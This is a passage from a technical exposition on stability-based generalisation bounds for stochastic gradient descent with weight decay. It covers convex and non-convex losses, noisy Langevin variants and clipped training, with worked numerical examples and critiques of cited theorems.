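Squared error has no finite L unless the weights stay in a bounded set. Lei and Ying (2020), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, replace L with a quantity that training itself makes small. A non-negative β-smooth loss satisfies

‖∇f(w; z)‖² ≤ 2β f(w; z).

A gradient step of size 1/β lowers the loss by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2β). The loss cannot fall below zero, so this decrease cannot exceed the current loss. Examples that the model already fits well therefore produce only small gradient updates.

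To use this, Lei and Ying swap each training example in turn for a fresh one and average the squared drift over all n swaps and over the draw of the data. If that average is s², they call the procedure on-average model stable with parameter s. For a non-negative β-smooth loss, their result implies

gap ≤ s √(2β E R_S) + βs²/2,

where R_S is the training loss of the final model. No gradient bound appears. For convex losses without decay, they also show that the average drift after T steps is at most (2√(2β)/n) Σ α_t E√(R_S[w_t]), and they bound s² by a similar sum.

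Weight decay fits into the drift bound easily. It leaves the pushes alone and shrinks each term by 1 − αλ at every later step. If the training loss settles at r or below and stays there for several memory lengths, the ceiling on the average drift becomes about

2√(2βr)/(λn).

For linear regression with inputs of length at most 1 and loss ½(⟨w,x⟩ − y)², β is 1. At a training loss of r = 0.02, √(2βr) = 0.2 replaces the infinite L, and with n = 50,000 and λ = 0.0005 the drift ceiling is 0.016. Decay also shrinks the large pushes from the start of training, when losses are high, which would otherwise stay in the sum permanently.

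Lei and Ying themselves apply their result to training without decay. They show that when some model has zero population risk, SGD with a constant step size reaches a population risk of order 1/n in about n steps. Even in this case, the stability bound of Hardt and colleagues gives order 1/√n at best.

They also relax convexity. The derivation at the start of this section needs every example's loss to be convex, but sometimes only the average is. One example is a method for training a classifier to rank positive examples above negative ones. With smooth losses and bounded gradients (penalty included), Lei and Ying need only the penalised training loss to be λ-strongly convex. For step sizes 2/(λ(t + t₀)), where t₀ is a constant, the root-mean-square drift is at most

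(4L/λ) (1/√(n(t + t₀)) + 1/n).

The first term appears because the loss on individual examples is allowed to be non-convex. After one pass over the data, this term is no larger than the second, and the total is at most 8L/(λn), four times the bound for convex losses.

### Guarantees for a single run

All of these bounds are averages. The high-probability bound of Feldman and Vondrák, which fails with probability at most p, carried extra factors of log n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, removed the last of them. For a loss between 0 and M, they bound the moments of the difference between population and empirical risk with explicit constants. Markov's inequality then gives, for p up to 0.13,

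|R − R_S| ≤ e · (33 ε log(1/p) + M√(2 log(1/p)/n))

with probability at least 1 − p.

The constants can make the bound for a single dataset too large to be informative at practical dataset sizes. With p = 0.05 and M = 1, the first term is about 269ε. For ε = 0.078 that is 21, although the loss never exceeds 1. The term drops below 1 only when ε is under 0.004, which takes more than a million training examples when L = 1 and λ = 0.0005. So the bound on the average gap can be informative even when the bound for a single dataset is not.

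A general bound that uses only ε and M may be improved in its constants, but its form cannot change much. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) constructs an ε-uniformly stable procedure whose gap reaches the order of ε log(1/p) + M√(log(1/p)/n), capped at M, with probability at least p. The procedure is artificial and very unlike SGD, with a number of features that grows exponentially in n. A sharper guarantee for SGD with weight decay would have to use another property, such as the curvature of the loss.

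The ε derived above is an average over SGD's random choices, so putting it into the high-probability bound limits only the gap averaged over many reruns on the same dataset. The gap in a single run could be larger.

Shuffled passes avoid this difficulty because the worst-case drift of Wu and colleagues holds for every order, including a fresh shuffle in each pass. Multiplying this drift by L gives a valid ε for the actual run. In the example with batches of 128, this stronger guarantee increases ε only from 0.080 to 0.081.

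With independent draws, the number of times a run picks a given example varies by chance. *L2-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Yuan and Li, 2023) accounts for this variation with the root-mean-square difference in loss between twin runs. Its theorem bounds the average size of the gap over reruns, so positive and negative gaps can no longer cancel. To get a guarantee for a single model, Yuan and Li train about log(1/p) models on part of the data and keep the one whose training loss is closest to its loss on the held-out data.

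Their analysis of SGD leaves out weight decay, but the variance of the decayed sum of pushes is easy to work out. It levels off at about 2αL²/(λnb) for batches of b independent draws. In the example with single draws, the bound on the drift has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.09, so an unlucky run can easily drift twice as far as the mean bound. With batches of 128, the standard deviation falls to 0.008.

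## Smooth non-convex losses: how much decay contraction needs

Without convexity, a gradient step on a shared example can push the twin runs apart. The expansion factor is then q = 1 + α(β − λ), and the average drift obeys

E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + α(β − λ)) E δ_t + 2αL/n, with δ₀ = 0 and αλ ≤ 1.

### The threshold at λ = β

The pushes again form a geometric series. For λ ≠ β it sums to

E δ_T ≤ (2L/((β − λ)n)) [(1 + α(β − λ))^T − 1].

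If λ is larger than β, the drift never exceeds 2L/((λ − β)n), however long training lasts. If λ equals β, every push stays at full size and the bound is 2αLT/n, which grows linearly with training time. If λ is smaller than β, the bound grows exponentially with training time.

The change around the threshold is abrupt. The table uses β = 1, L = 1, α = 0.1, n = 50,000 and 1,000 steps.

| Decay coefficient λ | Factor per step | Growth over 1,000 steps | Bound on the drift |
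|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 2.5 × 10⁴¹ | 9.9 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.0005 | 1.09995 | 2.4 × 10⁴¹ | 9.4 × 10³⁶ |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 21,000 | 8.4 |
| 0.99 | 1.001 | 2.7 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 0.00004 |

An ordinary weight decay of 0.0005 lowers the growth factor by only 4 to 5 per cent. Even at λ = 0.9, the bound is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

Simpler arguments give far tighter bounds here. Each step adds at most 2αL to the drift, so the drift is at most 200 after 1,000 steps. The probability that 1,000 single-example steps use the differing example is at most 0.02, so for a loss between 0 and 1, ε is at most 0.02 regardless of the decay. Lei (2023), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Optimization with Nonconvex and Nonsmooth Problems*, develops this second argument for any method whose result depends only on the examples it has drawn. The second argument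 gives no useful bound after a full pass over the data.

Smoothness alone does not prevent ε from growing exponentially with T. Theorem 7 of *Stability of SGD* gives a smooth non-convex loss for which ε is at least e^(aT/2)/n² at a constant step size, where a is a positive constant and T exceeds n. This loss cannot have bounded gradients, because bounded gradients limit the drift to 2αLT. Recent analyses still keep the exponential factor. For example, *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026), which studies training spread over many machines, has (1 + αβ)^T in its non-convex bound for constant step sizes.

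### What decay above the threshold does to a network

Weight decay λ above β gives stability by making the penalised loss strongly convex. The curvature of a β-smooth loss is never below −β, so the penalised loss has curvature of at least λ − β in every direction. The upper bound 2L/((λ − β)n) is the same as the one for the exact minimiser of a γ-strongly convex objective with γ = λ − β.

Decay this strong can make a neural network useless. For example, suppose a network with two weights u and v outputs uv and is trained to output 1 with the loss ½(uv − 1)². At the origin the curvature is −1 along the direction u = v, so β is at least 1 on any region around the origin. When λ is below 1, the network outputs 1 − λ at the minimum of the penalised loss, which is 0.9995 for λ = 0.0005. When λ is 1 or more, the minimum is at u = v = 0, and the network outputs 0.

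The same collapse happens in any network without bias terms that has at least two layers and an activation function equal to zero at zero. The gradient is then zero at w = 0 for every example, so an update leaves zero weights at zero. If the update contracts on a ball around the origin that contains the starting weights, it must shrink every weight vector in the ball towards zero. To learn from small starting weights, such a network must move away from the origin, and the negative curvature that pushes it away also pushes the twin runs apart.

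### Smaller steps and a late first encounter

Hardt and colleagues avoid exponential growth by letting the step size fall as c/t. Their Theorem 3.12 assumes a loss between 0 and 1 and no weight decay. Its proof splits the run at some step t₀.

With probability at most t₀/n, the runs have already used the differing example by then. In that case the proof allows the largest possible difference in loss, which is 1. Otherwise the drift is still zero at step t₀. From there on, a shared update multiplies distances by at most 1 + βc/t, which is at most e^(βc/t), so a push at step t grows by a factor of at most (T/t)^(βc) by the end. Summing the average pushes 2cL/(tn) with these weights gives

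ε ≤ t₀/n + (2L²/(βn)) (T/t₀)^(βc).

A later t₀ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best choice is

t₀ = (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) T^(βc/(βc+1)),

and with it the bound becomes (1 + 1/(βc)) t₀/n. (Hardt and colleagues have n − 1 in place of n.) Ignoring constants, this is T^(βc/(βc+1))/n, which always grows more slowly than T.

Every β in this argument measures growth, so β − λ can replace β throughout when λ < β and cλ ≤ 1. The exponent of T falls to (β − λ)c/((β − λ)c + 1). For example, with βc = 1 and λ = β/2, the bound drops from T^(1/2)/n to T^(1/3)/n.

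For example, suppose β = c = L = 1, n = 50,000 and training makes ten passes over the data, one example at a time, so T = 500,000. Without decay, t₀ is 1,000 and the bound is 0.04. With λ = 0.5, t₀ falls to 126 and the bound to about 0.008. At λ = β, the bound grows only logarithmically with T and equals (2cL²/n)(1 + log T), or about 0.0006. But λ = 0.0005 lowers the no-decay bound by only about 0.1 per cent, so here too decay has to be a sizeable fraction of β to matter.

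The schedule slows training greatly. In this example, the 500,000 step sizes add up to 13.7, a total that a constant step size of 0.1 reaches in 137 steps. Lei points out that with steps of c/t, optimisation theory guarantees only that the gradient of the training loss falls like 1/log T. A run that generalises well by this theorem may therefore have learned very little.

*Stability of SGD* gives a tighter bound for step sizes a/(βt), ε ≤ 16L²T^a/n^(1+a) for T above n. As stated, it cannot be right. The linear loss −Lzw is β-smooth for every β, and its stability under these steps is exactly (2aL²/(βn))(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T). With a = 1, β = 0.01, L = 1 and the same n and T, its stability is 0.055, while the bound gives 0.0032. A missing factor of 1/β explains part of the gap, but if T is a fixed multiple of n, the linear loss's stability also has a factor of about log T that the bound lacks.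 Theorem 3.12 is therefore a better starting point for adding weight decay.

### A claimed benefit at constant step size

In *Investigating the Role of Weight Decay in Enhancing Nonconvex SGD*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first theoretical proof that weight decay helps generalisation in non-convex optimisation. They assume that the loss is β-smooth, that single-example gradients have bounded variance, and that no gradient has norm greater than L. In their notation, unlike here, L is the smoothness constant and α is the factor that shrinks the weights.

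They also measure something other than the generalisation gap. On a non-convex loss, SGD may only reach a point where the training gradient is small, so, following Lei, they ask how long the gradient of the population risk is there. Its difference from the training gradient is at most of the order of σ/√n + B, where σ² bounds the variance and

B² = sup_z E‖∇f(w_T; z) − ∇f(w′_T; z)‖².

This is a stability measure for gradients instead of losses. Their Lemma 2 bounds it in two cases:

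| Shrinkage per step | In terms of λ | Further condition | Order of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most min{α², 1/(2T)} | λ ≤ min{α, 1/(2αT)} | none | √(T/n) |
| Exactly α | λ = 1 | β ≤ 1 | √(αT/n) |

The proof for small decay does not use the decay. It multiplies the largest possible squared difference between two gradients, 4L², by the chance of drawing the differing example, which is at most T/n. The same bound therefore holds without decay. Sun and colleagues report no significant advantage for small decay in convergence or generalisation.

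The proof for λ = 1 is in the *Appendix for Investigating the Role of Weight Decay in Enhancing Nonconvex SGD* (2025). Let d be the difference between the runs' weights and g the difference between their gradients. The new difference, (1 − α)d − αg, is a weighted average of d and −g, so its squared length is at most

(1 − α)‖d‖² + α‖g‖².

On a shared example, ‖g‖ is at most β‖d‖, so this bound becomes (1 − α(1 − β²))‖d‖², and the distance cannot grow if β ≤ 1. On the differing example, ‖g‖ is at most 2L, which adds at most 4αL² to the squared distance. The average squared drift over T steps is therefore at most 4αTL²/n.

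So the benefit appears at λ = 1 ≥ β, the same threshold as in the basic recursion. Sun and colleagues write that the condition is easy to satisfy, because one can divide the loss by its smoothness constant. Dividing f by β does give a loss with smoothness constant 1. But the update with λ = 1 on the rescaled loss is

w ← (1 − α)w − (α/β)∇f(w; z).

For the original loss, this is a step size of α/β with a decay coefficient of β, since (α/β) · β = α. Rescaling the loss rescales the required decay by the same factor, so only the ratio of λ to β matters, and it must still be at least 1.

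Their assumptions also imply a tighter bound. If β is below 1, each shared step shrinks the squared distance, and keeping this shrinkage in the sum gives a bound of 4L²/((1 − β²)n), which does not depend on T. If β is exactly 1, the drift is at most 2αL times the number of times the run draws the differing example, so the average squared drift is at most 4α²L²(T/n + T²/n²). For one pass with n = T = 50,000, L = 1 and α = 1/√T, this bound is 0.00016, while their formula gives 0.018.

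### What strong decay does to the training gradient

A stable run must also fit the data to be useful, so Sun and colleagues bound the gradient of the unpenalised training loss. Their Theorem 1 shows that with small decay and α = 1/√T, the average squared gradient falls like 1/√T, the usual rate for SGD. If κ is the largest absolute cosine of the angle between the training gradient and the weight vector at any point in the run, then with λ = 1 the average squared gradient falls like 1/((1 − κ)√T), so by this bound weight decay never speeds up training.

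Theorem 2 combines the two parts under the condition β ≤ 1, again with α = 1/√T. For small decay, the average length of the population gradient is of the order of

T^(−1/4) + √(T/n),

and the best stopping time, n^(2/3) steps, gives n^(−1/6). For a decay coefficient of 1 it is of the order of

T^(−1/4)/√(1 − κ) + T^(1/4)/√n,

and stopping after n/(1 − κ) steps gives ((1 − κ)n)^(−1/4). With n = 50,000 and constants ignored, n^(−1/6) is 0.16 and n^(−1/4) is 0.07. The improvement is real only if κ stays clearly below 1.

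Training with weight decay moves towards a point where κ = 1, although Sun and colleagues argue that this value is rare because it requires the gradient and the weights to lie on one line. At any nonzero minimiser of the penalised training loss, the gradient of the unpenalised loss equals −λw, so it points exactly opposite to the weights and the cosine is −1. With λ = 1 and β < 1, the penalised loss is strongly convex, and SGD with small steps settles near its single minimiser. As SGD gets closer to a nonzero minimiser, κ approaches 1 and the theorem becomes weaker.

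### The image-classification experiments

Sun and colleagues tested three standard image classifiers: VGG16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet20 on CIFAR-100 and ResNet18 on ImageNet. They started with a step size of 0.1 and multiplied it by 0.2 every 30 epochs. They used batches of 128 on CIFAR and 256 on ImageNet. They tried decay coefficients from 0.0005 to 0.05 on CIFAR and from 0.000005 to 0.0005 on ImageNet, as well as no decay.

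Training loss fell fastest without decay and more slowly as decay grew. Every decay value improved test loss and test accuracy except 0.05, at which VGG16 failed to converge. The best test accuracy came at 0.001 for VGG16 and ResNet20, and at 0.000005 for ResNet18. The cosine between the gradient and the weights stayed far below 1 throughout.

These results support the use of moderate weight decay, but they don't test the theorem. The theorem's benefit requires λ = 1, which at a step size of 0.1 would remove a tenth of every weight at each step. The largest λ in the experiments was 20 times smaller, and one network already failed to train with it. The best λ on ImageNet falls in the small-decay case, where the theory shows no advantage. Training for about 90 epochs takes some 450,000 steps, so 1/(2T) is about 10⁻⁶, and the shrinkage per step is at most half of that. At the initial step size,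 the best values on CIFAR lie between the two cases, so neither half of the theorem applies.

The low cosines probably have a cause unrelated to the theorem. ResNets normalise their internal signals, so rescaling most of their weights leaves the output unchanged, which makes the gradient perpendicular to those weights.

Something else must explain why such small decay helps. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argue that in vision networks trained for many passes over the data, weight decay changes the course of optimisation and strengthens a regularising effect that SGD already has. They consider this different from the role weight decay plays in classical learning theory.

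### Is the curvature along the path milder?

β is a worst-case bound on curvature over every example and every weight vector, while the twin runs visit only a small region. It also covers positive curvature, although only negative curvature makes nearby runs separate when steps are small.

The second point leads to a better threshold. Suppose that the curvature of every example's loss lies between −ρ and β, with ρ smaller than β. Lei calls such a loss ρ-weakly convex. The multipliers 1 − α(h + λ) then give

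q = 1 − α(λ − ρ) for α ≤ 2/(β + 2λ − ρ),

so any λ above ρ is enough, and the ceiling on the drift is 2L/((λ − ρ)n). This helps when a loss curves steeply upward but only slightly downward. It does not rescue the two-weight network, whose curvature at the origin is −1.

The condition could also hold only later in training, after the weights have left the origin. The argument from Theorem 3.12 then applies. For a loss between 0 and 1, if shared updates shrink the distance by a factor of 1 − αμ at every step after t₀, then

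ε ≤ t₀/n + 2L²/(μn).

An expanding phase of 500 single-example steps would add only 0.01 at n = 50,000. But the phase has to end well within the first pass, because after a full shuffled pass the runs have certainly used the differing example.

Measurements of large positive curvature make the original condition look worse. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, analyses why full-batch gradient descent on neural networks drives the sharpness to 2/α. The smoothness constant is at least as large as the sharpness, because the average loss cannot curve more than its most curved example. A decay coefficient above β would then make αλ greater than 2, while the lemma needs αλ ≤ 1. No decay coefficient can meet both conditions. (SGD with small batches often settles at lower curvature.)

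In the direction of sharpest curvature, one step multiplies a small difference by roughly −1. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) describes the resulting oscillations as linearly unstable but bounded in practice. Weight decay cannot damp these oscillations by contraction, because it moves the multiplier from −1 to −1 − αλ.

In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) study training with this expansion, where they note that earlier theory based on contraction does not apply. They bound the worst generalization gap over the whole set of weights on which training eventually moves. The bound depends on a "sharpness dimension", which they compute from how strongly an update stretches or shrinks distances in each direction. They tested it on fully connected networks and on transformers, including GPT-2.

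Weak decay might matter more in such a theory than it does for the drift. Tuci and colleagues build on the Lyapunov dimension, which is roughly the number of directions, counted from the most expanding, needed for contraction to cancel expansion. With decay, a perfectly flat direction contributes −αλ to the cancellation instead of nothing. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, cancelling one direction that expands by 5 per cent per step takes about 1,000 flat directions, and a network with millions of weights may have that many.

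Other bounds also compare the twin runs but use local curvature instead of β. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) list two in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, one by Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) and one by Lei and co-authors (2026) that combines the optimisation error with local curvature.

*Stability of SGD* restates the 2018 result. For step sizes b/t, it replaces β in the exponent of Theorem 3.12 with a quantity based on the average curvature at the initial weights, plus a correction for how far training moves the weights. But it requires b to be at most 1/(8β² log T²). When β ≥ 1, steps this small let a difference in the weights grow by less than 7 per cent over the whole run, even at the worst-case curvature, so there is almost no growth for milder curvature or weight decay to reduce.

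*Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the local-curvature bound with the best numerical results. It bounds the generalization gap using how much information the final weights contain about the training data, rather than by comparing twin runs. The bound is small when independently trained models differ mainly in directions where the loss is flat. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it was only a few percentage points above the true gap and followed the gap as the batch size changed, whereas an earlier bound of this kind rose as the gap fell. Computing the bound requires several trained models and the curvature of the loss on new data. It gives no threshold for λ, so using it to compare decay values requires training a new set of models for each one.

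## Small decay on non-convex losses: bounded weights and added noise

Decay weaker than the smoothness constant β cannot make every update contract, but any positive λ limits how far training can carry the weights. If no example's gradient is longer than L and αλ ≤ 1, a single update gives

‖w_{t+1}‖ ≤ (1 − αλ)‖w_t‖ + αL.

At a distance L/λ from the origin, decay removes αL, which is the most that the gradient can add. Weights that start inside the ball of radius L/λ therefore stay inside it. If they start outside, the excess shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − αλ per step. (The weights of the optimiser AdamW obey a similar bound, coordinate by coordinate.)

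Two runs inside the ball are at most 2L/λ apart. The recursion δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αλ)δ_t + 2αL, which holds at every step even without convexity, gives the same limit for any starting point:

δ_T ≤ (2L/λ)(1 − (1 − αλ)^T).

This bound is n times the one for convex losses, because with a non-convex loss every example might push the two runs apart, not only the one that differs. The bound therefore doesn't shrink as n grows. With L = 1 and λ = 0.0005, the weights can be up to 2,000 from the origin and the runs up to 4,000 apart.

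### What the ball is worth

Multiplying by L gives ε ≤ 2L²/λ. But inside the ball, the loss on any example differs from its value at w = 0 by at most L²/λ, which is half the stability bound. The bound is therefore small only when training can reduce the loss very little. For example, if the bound is 0.1, training can lower the loss by at most 0.05 from its value at w = 0.

A one-dimensional example nearly reaches the limit. Every shared example has the loss −√(1 + w²), and the differing example has the loss −w in one dataset and +w in the other, so L = 1 and β = 1. With λ = 0.5, the penalised loss of the shared examples has a local maximum at 0 and minima at about −1.73 and 1.73. Both runs start at 0 and stay there until they draw the differing example, which moves them to opposite sides of 0. Steps on the shared examples then take each run to the minimum on its side. The drift ends up at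 about 3.46, compared with the limit of 4, however large n is.

If both runs start at w = 1 instead, they nearly always end up in the same valley. The penalised loss has a curvature of 0.375 there, so the mean drift is about 2/(0.375n), or 5.3/n. But uniform stability must hold for every dataset, including one whose ridge passes through the starting point.

A loss that is almost convex has a better bound. Suppose that each example's loss is a smooth convex function plus a remainder whose gradient is never longer than a. On a shared example, the convex part contracts by 1 − αλ for small enough steps, and the remainder adds at most 2αa. The ceiling on the average drift is then at most

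2a/λ + 2L/(λn).

When a = 0, this bound is the same as the convex bound. With L = 1, λ = 0.01, n = 50,000 and a = 0.0001, it is 0.02 + 0.004 = 0.024. The bound holds even if the remainder is sharply curved, as long as the remainder's gradient stays small.

### Dissipativity leads to the same limit

Zhu, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-Time Wasserstein Stability Bounds for (Noisy) Stochastic Gradient Descent*, reach a limit of this kind from a more general condition, dissipativity. For positive constants m and K, the gradient g of the training objective on any example has to satisfy

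⟨g(u) − g(v), u − v⟩ ≥ m‖u − v‖² − K.

When u and v are far apart, the first term on the right dominates and gradient steps pull them together. When they are close, K allows gradient steps to push them apart.

Weight decay makes any loss with bounded gradients dissipative. Let r = ‖u − v‖. The penalised gradient is ∇f(w) + λw, and two gradients of f differ by at most 2L, so the inner product is at least λr² − 2Lr. Since (√(λ/2)·r − L√(2/λ))² cannot be negative,

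2Lr ≤ (λ/2)r² + 2L²/λ.

Substituting this gives the condition with m = λ/2 and K = 2L²/λ.

Theorem 12 of Zhu and colleagues bounds the mean squared distance between the runs. Its proof shows that a step on a shared example turns a squared distance δ² into at most

(1 − αm)δ² + 2αK.

The term 2αK appears at every step, so it does not shrink as n grows. The recursion settles at 2K/m, to which the differing example adds terms of order 1/n. With the values from weight decay,

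2K/m = 2 · (2L²/λ) · (2/λ) = 8L²/λ².

The theorem bounds the squared distance, so the persistent distance is √8·L/λ, or about 2.8L/λ, which is about 41 per cent more than the 2L/λ from the simple recursion. Dividing λr² differently between m and K makes this distance larger. Using a fraction s of λ to absorb 2Lr gives a squared persistent distance of 2L²/(s(1 − s)λ²), which is smallest at s = 1/2.

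The theorem also requires a step size α below m/(K₁² + 64D²K₂²), where K₁ is the smoothness constant of the penalised loss, D bounds the size of the data, and K₂ measures how strongly the gradient depends on the data. With β = 1 and λ = 0.0005, the K₁ term alone limits α to about 0.00025, whereas the simple recursion allows any α up to 2,000.

For a loss known only to have bounded gradients, dissipativity therefore adds nothing to the ball argument. The theorem is more useful when the loss itself gives a large m or a small K, or has unbounded gradients. Zhu and colleagues give robust regression and certain networks with one hidden layer as examples of dissipative problems. They call K the level of non-convexity, with K = 0 meaning strong convexity.

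### Noise and the distance between distributions

Adding random noise to each update can restore a bound that shrinks with n. The standard version is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. With weight decay, its update is

w ← (1 − αλ)w − α∇f(w; z) + √(2α/τ) ξ,

where ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers. The constant τ is the inverse temperature, so a larger τ means less noise.

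If both runs use the same noise, it cancels in the difference between their weights. The drift recursion is then the same as without noise, including the limit 2L/λ. To benefit from noise, the proof has to compare the distributions of the final weights instead of two particular paths.

The 1-Wasserstein distance does this. For two distributions μ and ν, consider every way of pairing a random draw X from μ with a draw Y from ν. Then

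W₁(μ, ν) = the smallest possible value of E‖X − Y‖.

Twin runs with shared random choices are one such pairing, so E δ_T is at least W₁. Stability doesn't depend on the pairing, so ε is at most L times W₁.

Without noise, this changes nothing in the two-valley example. One run always ends near 1.73 and the other near −1.73, so every pairing gives a distance of 3.46. With τ = 20 and α = 0.1, the noise added at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each run crosses the ridge roughly once every 20,000 steps. For small steps, the long-run density of the weights is proportional to e^(−τF), where F is the penalised training loss. Changing one example tilts F only slightly, so both runs spend nearly half their time in each valley. Integrating the two densities gives W₁ ≈ 120/n, which is 0.0024 for n = 50,000.

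*Time-independent Generalization Bounds for SGLD in Non-convex Settings* (Farghly and Rebeschini, 2021) uses reflection coupling, a pairing from Eberle, to bound W₁ in general. When two runs use the same data, one receives the other's noise reflected across the plane halfway between them. The noise moves the runs in opposite directions along the line that joins them, so the distance between them fluctuates and can reach zero, after which they move together.

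The proof measures distance with an increasing concave function g. Random fluctuations lower the average of a concave function, and Eberle constructs g so that this decrease outweighs the expansion at short range. At long range, weight decay contracts the distance. The average of g(distance) then shrinks by a factor of e^(−α/C₁) per step, for some constant C₁.

A batch of b examples contains the differing one with probability b/n. In that case the proof stops using mirrored noise and lets the distance grow by up to 2αL. Summing these pushes gives, for a version in which the weights move continuously while each batch is in use,

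ε ≤ 4L²c₁(C₁ + α) · b/(n − b),

however long training lasts. For λ < β, the constants are C₁ = c₁c₂ and

c₁ = exp(2τL²(β − λ)/λ²), c₂ = 8(τL²/λ + 1)/λ.

One factor of c₁ comes from the slow contraction and the other from converting g back to ordinary distance. The paper's equation for the constant in the final theorem has a minimum of c₁ and 1 where the proof needs a maximum. Taken literally, the minimum would remove one of the two exponential factors.

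This bound has a factor b that the convex bounds did not have, and for full batches it grows indefinitely with time. Both problems come from the proof. One can first compare two runs that use the same data but start from different weights, where the contraction always applies, and then change the data for a single step from the same weights. Changing the data adds at most 2αL/n on average, times a factor of at most e^(αβ). The triangle inequality for the g-distance then gives a bound of order 4L²c₁(C₁ + α)/n for every batch size, including full batches.

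### How large the constants are

The table compares the noise bound with the bound from the ball for L = β = τ = 1, n = 50,000, one example per step and small step sizes. At λ = 1, it uses the simpler constants that apply when λ is at or above the threshold.

| Decay coefficient λ | Bound on ε from the ball | Bound on ε with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4,000 | about 10 to the power of 6.9 million |
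| 0.1 | 20 | about 10¹⁵⁵ |
| 0.5 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.0013 |

At this sample size, adding noise improves on the ball only when λ is a large fraction of β. In that range, noise also improves on the noise-free recursion, which grows exponentially with training time at λ = 0.9.

The constant is large partly because noise can take a long time to carry a run over a ridge. The typical crossing time grows exponentially with τ times the height of the ridge. In the two-valley example at λ = 0.0005, the ridge is about 1,000 high, so with τ = 1 a run would effectively never cross. The constant is also large because the proof is very loose. With λ = 0.5 and τ = 20, it bounds W₁ by about 8 × 10⁷²/n, while the true long-run value is 120/n.

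More noise makes the constant smaller but can overwhelm training. With L = β = 1 and λ = 0.0005, reducing the exponent in c₁ to 1 requires a τ of about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. Noise and decay alone then give each weight a long-run standard deviation of 1/√(τλ), or about 126,000. Without noise, the gradient could never move the whole weight vector more than 2,000 from the origin.

Ordinary training takes discrete steps, which also adds a term to the bound. For SGLD, the theorem of Farghly and Rebeschini replaces b/n with b/n + √(αd), where α is the step size and d is the number of weights. To keep the second term at order 1/n, they set α in proportion to 1/(n²d). For n = 50,000 and 10 million weights, this is 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, ignoring constants. With L = 1, the gradient could move the weights by at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ over a billion steps of that size.

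Farghly and Rebeschini also prove a version without a gradient bound, for losses with ⟨∇f(w), w⟩ ≥ m‖w‖² − c. This condition compares each weight vector with the origin instead of with another run's weights. The rate is then b/(n√α) + √α, and the constants also grow exponentially with d. In the introduction, they recommend α proportional to 1/n, which gives a rate of 1/√n for a fixed batch size. In a later remark they recommend 1/√n, but this would make the second term n^(−1/4), so 1/n is the right choice.

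Theorem 9 of Zhu and colleagues avoids the discretisation error by working with the discrete updates directly. The noise needs only finite variance and a continuous density that is positive everywhere. If two runs lie in a bounded region, a single noisy step has some probability of taking both to the same place. Outside that region, dissipativity pulls them back. Together these give a bound on W₁ of order b/n that does not grow with time.

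The bound's constant is again very large, because one noisy step must be able to merge runs from anywhere in the region. With K = 2L²/λ and m = λ/2, the region's radius is at least about 4L/λ, or 8,000 for L = 1 and λ = 0.0005. The theorem limits the step size to about 0.00025 for β = 1, and its noise is proportional to the step size. For Gaussian noise of at most unit variance per weight, the paper's explicit lower bound on the merging probability is then below e^(−10¹⁵). The stability bound contains the reciprocal of this number, so no realistic dataset is large enough to make it informative.

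### Accepting some growth with time

A bound that grows slowly with training can be far smaller than one that never grows. Mou, Wang and colleagues (2018) give one in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*. For a bounded loss, their stability bound has the order

L√(ταT)/n.

The argument uses noise to hide small differences between the two runs' gradients, so neither run has to cross a ridge. With L = 1, τ = 20, α = 0.1 and ten passes over 50,000 examples, the resulting bound is 0.02, ignoring constants.

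But that much noise would probably ruin a neural network, because at λ = 0.0005 it gives each weight a long-run standard deviation of 10. Reducing this to 0.01 would leave the weights usable, but it requires τ = 20 million. The same formula then gives a bound of 20, which is too large to be informative.

Weight decay enters the other bound of Mou and colleagues, which uses PAC-Bayesian theory. This theory limits the gap by how far the distribution of trained weights is from one chosen without looking at the data. The bound falls only like 1/√n, but ℓ2 regularisation makes each step's contribution fade exponentially as training continues, so large early gradients matter little by the end. The bound also replaces L with the actual lengths of the gradients during training. Farghly and Rebeschini list its rate as √(log(T + 1)/n), which still grows with time, but very slowly.

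The exponential fading resembles the memory of 1/(αλ) steps in the convex case. The noise removes the need for convexity, but the bound decreases more slowly with n.

### Clipped gradients and diffusion models

Many networks have no gradient bound L, because their gradients grow with the weights. The ball argument still works if every gradient within some radius R has length at most λR. The network with two weights u and v and loss ½(uv − 1)² does not meet this condition for any λ up to 1, since the longest gradient in a ball of radius R is R(1 + R²/2).

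Gradient clipping solves this by shortening every gradient longer than some cap c to length c. The weights then approach a ball of radius c/λ, and the drift is at most 2c/λ. Converting the drift into a difference in loss still requires a bound on the unclipped gradient, but only for weights inside the ball. Clipping does not increase the smoothness constant, because it projects each gradient onto a ball of radius c.

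Farghly and colleagues (2025) analyse diffusion models trained with both clipping and weight decay. These models learn a score function, which points from a noisy image towards more probable images. Stability is especially important for them because the training objective has a single best score function, and sampling perfectly from it reproduces the training images. Farghly and colleagues therefore compare the score functions learned from neighbouring datasets instead of the weights. Like the Wasserstein distance, their measure uses the best pairing of the two runs' random choices.

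For SGD with clipping, weight decay and a sufficiently fast-falling step size, they bound the gap by a quantity of order

T^(cv/(cv+1))/n,
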